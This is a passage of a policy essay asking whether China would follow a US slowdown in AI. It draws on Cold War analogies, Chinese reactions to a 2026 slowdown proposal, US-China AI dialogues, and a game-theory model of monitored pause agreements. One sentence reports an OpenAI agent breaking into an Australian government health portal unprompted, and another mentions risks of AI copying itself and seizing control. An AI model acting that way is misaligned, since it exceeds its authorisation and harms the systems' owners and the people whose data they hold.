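1. Soviet military leaders wanted tests for new weapons, and most urgently for defences against missiles.
2. In the spring of 1961 Soviet leaders probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. By July or August it was clear that the Americans weren't about to.
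3. The two sides were in a dispute over Berlin. Soviet shows of strength had failed to win concessions, and a nuclear test was a more forceful one.
4. Moscow probably made the decision in late July. It had been preparing its test site for many months, in case it wanted to use it.

The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing within weeks and atmospheric testing the following April. British ministers, by contrast, were very reluctant to resume, and neither the military nor the scientists pushed hard for tests, according to the government archives used in Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*. A rival's return to testing evidently didn't put the same pressure on every country.

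McDonnell compares the moratorium with two other American attempts at nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union. He finds that cooperation lasts longer when neither side worries that the other is gaining more, when leaders are willing to give up short-term advantages, and when cheating is hard to hide. By 1961 the moratorium was weak on all three. Soviet generals thought they were behind, the Berlin crisis made an immediate show of strength attractive, and nobody could be sure of detecting underground tests.

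A joint pause in AI could also end because of an unrelated quarrel, most obviously one over Taiwan. One side could use the pause to collect data, buy chips and plan experiments, then restart at full speed when it chose. The restart would probably matter sooner in AI than it did in 1961. The American estimate then was that new Soviet tests were very unlikely to produce usable weapons within months, while a company can put a finished AI model to work almost at once.

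Countries that were further behind had less reason to hold back. France took no part in the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. According to the American estimate, China had almost certainly urged Moscow not to agree to a ban. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all tests except those underground, but France and China refused to join, and China tested its own bomb the next year. South Korea or France might similarly object to an AI agreement that kept them in a distant third place.

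### The supersonic airliner

Supersonic airliners are closer to AI in that companies hoped to sell them. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in November 1962. President Kennedy announced an American competitor the following June, and Boeing later won the contract. In March 1971, after the government had spent close to $1 billion, both houses of Congress voted to stop funding it. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic boom and possible damage to the atmosphere. Supporters warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation and its airlines would have to buy foreign aircraft.

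The rival governments knew about the vote at once and carried on. They had no American lead to follow, because the Soviet Tu-144 and Concorde had both flown by March 1969, and Boeing never finished a prototype. Soviet designers were interested in Concorde, though, and in 1965 French police arrested the head of the Soviet airline's Paris office, who was carrying documents about it. Britain and France wanted to protect jobs and prestige, and their treaty made it hard for either to withdraw.

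After the United States withdrew from the race to build a supersonic airliner, Britain, France and the Soviet Union put theirs into service but lost a great deal of money. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in 1973, and only British Airways and Air France flew it regularly. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. American companies kept dominating the market with slower, larger aircraft such as the Boeing 747, and Europe later became a serious competitor through Airbus, which made ordinary jets. The United States also made Concorde less useful by banning civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. A country with a large market can withdraw from a race and still affect how much the others gain from it.

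AI already has over a billion users, so a rival that took the lead would probably gain much more from it than Britain and France gained from Concorde. The comparison would fit better if China ended up with slightly better frontier models while American companies made more money from putting AI to use. Congress also cancelled the American airliner partly because it looked like a bad investment, so the case is weak evidence of how rivals respond when a country holds back something valuable.

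People have held back other technologies without any obvious race. In a 2022 essay, Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, listed some of them, including human cloning, geoengineering and gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. China has enforced such restraint too. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. These examples show that countries don't develop everything they can. But many officials in Washington and Beijing think AI might decide a war, which few governments expected of cloning or embryo editing.

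### The German bomb and the missile gap

How a rival responds matters only if the rival is racing. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two occasions when Americans wrongly thought they were in a race.

Many scientists called for an American atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Yet in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments minister and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The American project took 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944. It also made the bomb easier for others to build. Soviet spies stole the project's secrets, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was nearly a copy of an American one.

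According to the article, the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. It is more troubling that the project carried on after November 1944, when American investigators found German papers showing how little progress Germany had made. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the original reason for the project had gone. By then the United States had spent most of the money, was still at war with Japan and was thinking about the Soviet Union. An American AI race with China could likewise continue despite good evidence that China was not racing, because by then the companies would have other reasons to keep going.

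In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. The US Army and Navy disagreed, but policymakers gave their view little weight. The Bulletin article quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner at the time, who wrote that by the autumn of 1961 the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States about 40. The American intelligence estimate from that September, since declassified, gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead by either count. The article argues that the rush to close the supposed gap brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to decide whether to respond to a warning of attack.

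Mistakes like these could be easier to make about AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that people can count missiles and aircraft but have no equally good way to measure AI. A satellite photograph eventually settled the missile question. With AI, one test can put China a few weeks behind and another can put it most of a year behind. The Bulletin article also includes a warning from the AI researcher Missy Cummings that a country could fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily trying to match it.

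People began applying these lessons to AI several years ago. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) compared American worries about Chinese AI with earlier fears of the Soviet Union and Japan, and said it was unclear what winning would mean. That is still a good question, but they also argued that AI would only make small improvements to existing weapons for the foreseeable future, which looks wrong now that models can break into computer systems on their own. In 2022 the Bulletin article argued that Americans shouldn't panic about an "AI gap" because they led in chips, research and talent. The United States still has far more chips, but Chinese models have come within months of American ones.

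Others doubt that rivals react to each other as much as talk of a race implies. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in the 1970s that the United States had not started an arms race with the Soviet Union, and Colin Gray, who stressed each country's own reasons for arming. The online magazine War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies that officials and scholars began because they doubted that each side was mainly reacting to the other.

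If they are right, neither American restraint nor American progress will do much to change how fast China develops AI. The germ weapons case only partly supports each of these claims. The Soviet programme had deep domestic roots, but Ovchinnikov and Smirnov needed the American threat, real or imagined, to get it enlarged.

### How much weight the cases can bear

Different examples can support different conclusions. The Bulletin article was written to warn against false alarms and uses two of them as examples. A writer warning against complacency could cite the CIA's July 1949 estimate that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The same writer could cite the Soviet germ programme, about which American intelligence was poor in the 1970s. McDonnell was more careful and deliberately included both successes and failures,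 but all three of his cases involve the same two countries in the first decades of the Cold War.

The Soviet Union is the main rival in almost all of these cases. Unlike today's China, it traded little with the United States, had no private companies competing for customers, and could keep a project with dozens of sites secret for decades. Five cases is also a small sample, and they are not independent. For example, the same Soviet leaders finished the Tu-144 and enlarged the germ programme.

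No leader in these cases slowed down a technology that had all the features that matter most in AI: it was valuable, improving quickly and partly copied by its main rival. The germ weapons case is most like AI in copying, the moratorium in military value, and the airliner in commercial competition. The cases give some support to the prediction that China would continue if the United States slowed down, because rivals with their own reasons to continue usually did. They are a poor guide to how fast China would progress, because none of the followers had to rely on a leader's newest work to keep up.

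## Whether Beijing would answer restraint with restraint

Beijing has not said whether it would slow AI development if the United States did. Chinese officials and state media attacked Amodei's pacing plan in September 2026, but the plan also called for tighter chip controls on China. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to an offer without new controls. The two governments have since agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have announced no limit on how fast either country develops AI.

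### What Chinese officials objected to

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated an executive's blog post like White House policy. Trump had rejected the slowdown within a day. The state-run Global Times also quoted Chinese researchers who disliked the plan. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while restricting its access to chips and openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

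Two days later the newspaper argued that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate were trying to contain China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who doubted that American companies would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Another trade researcher, Zhou Mi, said that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate.

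If Washington dropped the chip controls, only some of these objections would disappear. Xiang's mostly would, because he objected to the United States asking China to cooperate while also restricting it. Ma's would remain, because he thinks the slowdown itself is a pretence, and only proof that American laboratories had really slowed down could overcome that objection. Zhou's position is compatible with a joint slowdown.

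The Foreign Ministry was more careful than the newspaper's experts. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the slowdown debate by warning against fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition". He called for all parties to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit, which neither accepts nor rules out a slower pace. On 28 September, after Washington had agreed to regular talks, Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Beijing evidently responds better to an invitation to talk than to a plan for widening the American lead, but it gives up very little by being willing to talk.

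### Chinese concern about the dangers

In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. China's own AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, includes the danger that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. But the framework is guidance, and companies can follow it without slowing down.

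Some Chinese scientists have asked for more. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, met Yoshua Bengio and other foreign researchers in Beijing, and together they proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. That is close to the limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed two years later. In May 2024 Zhipu joined 15 other companies in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds they would set themselves. But the scientists can't bind Chinese companies, and the companies can set their thresholds high.

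China's pre-release reviews bind companies. Since August 2023, anyone offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to assess its security and register it with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the first risk it lists is content that violates "socialist core values". The rules don't apply to models that companies develop but don't offer to the public. Beijing could therefore quickly delay releases using its existing officials and procedures, but the reviews give it no ready way to limit research inside a laboratory.

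Beijing also wants a leading role in writing international rules. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025, was founded in July 2026. At a conference in Shanghai that month, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The organisation could one day bring countries that Washington has little influence over into a safety agreement. For now, its main attraction for most members is probably access to Chinese technology, which would spread AI faster.

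The evidence of Chinese concern about AI is consistent, and most of it predates Amodei's essay, so it can't be dismissed as a reply to him. But Chinese officials usually talk about controlling AI and seldom about slowing its development. They could sincerely want control and still believe that China can achieve it without slowing down, as the Trump administration believes about the United States.

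### What the two governments have agreed

The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and their officials began separate talks on AI:

- **May, Beijing.** Trump and Xi announced new channels for dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found their promise uncertain, while scholars at Fudan University thought the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were good.
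- **20 to 23 September, New York and Washington.** Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent set up an AI dialogue within their trade talks and held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider consultations as candid and constructive.
- **24 September, Washington.** Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue by November. The White House terms in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) match those in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), except that Trump prefers the term "super intelligence".
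- **19 November, Shenzhen.** Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, as iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports.

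The governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Such an agreement would go further than Joe Biden's November 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could also conflict with the Chinese military's plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the military wants AI to decide faster than its opponents.

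The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Australia found that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal without anyone ordering it to. If an American agent did that to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents. They would then need to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. The channel might eventually help with a slowdown too, because accident reports could give each government evidence of danger that didn't come from a rival's executives.

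None of this limits the pace of development, and Trump doesn't want it to. So far Washington has offered no restraint for Beijing to respond to. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China at a year or more (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

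### Imitation without a treaty

China could follow a US slowdown without signing an agreement. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. Both acted without a treaty or inspectors. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, both leaders wanted these weapons in safer places, and each country kept more than enough missiles to deter the other. Giving up progress in AI would be a larger sacrifice than those cuts were.

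Beijing would most plausibly copy American measures that resemble what it already does. If Congress required a month of safety tests before each release, Chinese regulators could add similar tests to their existing reviews. They might want to, since a model that helps people attack computer systems endangers the Communist Party too. A cap on research compute would be much harder to copy, because it would keep Chinese laboratories behind, as it would Mistral, just when they had a chance to catch up.

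Neither government could easily see whether the other had slowed down. If American companies released fewer models, Chinese officials could not tell from outside whether research had slowed or the companies were only holding back finished models. If Chinese progress slowed, Washington would have similar trouble telling whether China was holding back or was short of chips and American models to copy, so Beijing might get no credit for restraint. Amodei's independent evaluators could help Chinese officials judge whether American companies had slowed, if they published enough about each laboratory's pace and the officials believed them, but China has no equivalent evaluators.

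Uncertainty about Beijing's response matters less if the first step is small. The United States could try a short, visible delay and return to full speed if China did nothing, losing a small part of its lead. This would provide better evidence of Beijing's intentions than editorials do. If China did not respond, the result would be harder to interpret, because Chinese leaders might reasonably wait to see whether a few months of restraint lasted.

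### Plan A and Gan's agreement game

The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, is far more ambitious. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would continue development until AI reached the level of top human experts in 2035, pause, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited clusters. Research would also be open to view.

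Counting chips is easier than judging what a model can do, but inspectors would need to know how many chips to look for. Published estimates of China's AI compute differ by a factor of three, so a country might be able to leave a large cluster out of its declaration without anyone noticing. Inspections could also reveal secrets. An American company that opened its research to Chinese inspectors would help Chinese companies catch up, unless it could prove what it was doing without revealing its methods.

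Gan uses a simple game to work out when such an agreement could hold. Each country chooses to pause or to advance, and its payoff depends on what both do. The payoffs come from five assumptions:

- Each country values survival at 1 and control of the future at 4.
- The countries share control equally if both pause or both advance. If only one advances and the other does not respond in time, it gets full control.
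- The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.
- A catastrophe wipes out everything of value to either country.
- Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
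| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If its rival pauses, it gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei described to ChinaTalk.

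Monitoring can change the result by making a secret advance risky. Suppose inspectors would discover one at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond before it loses its position. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught in time faces a restarted race and gets only 1.0. Gan's condition for cooperation has two parts:

1. **Cheating must not pay.** The possible loss from being caught must outweigh the extra gain from getting away with it. With these payoffs, mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.
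2. **Monitoring must be worth its price.** Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056.

Together these require a response window of at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, inspections would have to be so intensive that at least one country would rather race than accept them.

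In Gan's example, the weaker country's window, the time it would need to catch up with a paused leader, starts at 12 months. Inspectors would then have only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government worried about its survival would probably demand much better odds, which would cost more.

The catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies. Gan assumes that companies keep adding chips, since they still have customers to serve, and that total compute doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more compute to use. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and to 5.74 months after two, although neither country's models have improved. It drops below the required 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on the agreement is no longer worth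 the monitoring it needs.

That date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace, not 13% | 8.0 |
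| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The row with the stronger follower, whose catch-up time starts at about nine months, may fit China better than the original example. An agreement that held for eight months would be far too short for Plan A's five-year pause, unless monitoring became much cheaper. Limiting new chips would also help, because if neither country's research capacity grew, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stay the same and the window would not shrink. However, ordinary customers in both countries would then face a chip shortage.

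Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Under the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after discovering a cheat. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and monitoring doesn't deter cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only after about six months of safety research and ends after about ten months. The example also counts being overtaken during the pause as a serious defeat, but in Gan's simulation a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would pass the leader and then lose to it after the restart.

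Whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma also depends on the payoffs. If the chance of a catastrophe when one country advances alone were above 34%, instead of 20%, each would prefer to pause as long as the other did. That would be the assurance game that Rendall and colleagues' argument implies, in which inspectors would mainly have to reassure each side. Better evidence that AI is dangerous could therefore help an agreement more than a better way of counting chips. Even then, both countries could keep racing because neither trusted the other to stop.

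### Do chip controls help or hurt?

People who favour chip controls argue that China is more likely to negotiate if it can't win. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. If the controls widened the lead, Beijing might give up that hope and settle for an agreement. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. With fewer chips, China would need longer to catch up after cheating, so Washington would have more time to respond.

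The opposing argument is that controls make American calls for restraint look like an attempt to keep China behind. Xiang and the commerce ministry both drew that conclusion in September. China would also have less to gain from a pause that froze a large American lead. In Gan's game, which includes this effect, the follower is more tempted to cheat if the leader expects to win 60% of control in a race instead of half, and cooperation can then last only until month 2.9.

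Events in November gave each side some support. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, yet Xi welcomed Trump at the airport and promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Controls evidently don't stop Beijing from talking. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thinks China needs good relations with Trump to prevent further controls, which suggests that controls give Washington bargaining power. But Xi did not offer to slow anything down in return.

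Controls also affect how easily inspectors could check an agreement. They limit China's stock of chips, so a secret programme would have fewer to use. But they encourage smuggling and domestic production, which leave fewer sales records outside China than legal imports from Nvidia do. In a CNBC interview after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200s it was allowed to buy because it was building its own chip industry. As that industry grows, an offer to lift the controls will be worth less to Beijing, and inspectors will depend more on access to Chinese factories.

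Controls probably make China less likely to follow an American slowdown of its own accord, because they give Chinese officials good reason to doubt the motive for it. They could still help secure a verified agreement if Washington agreed to relax them in exchange. That would take a president who wants to negotiate the pace of AI, and so far Trump has not wanted to.
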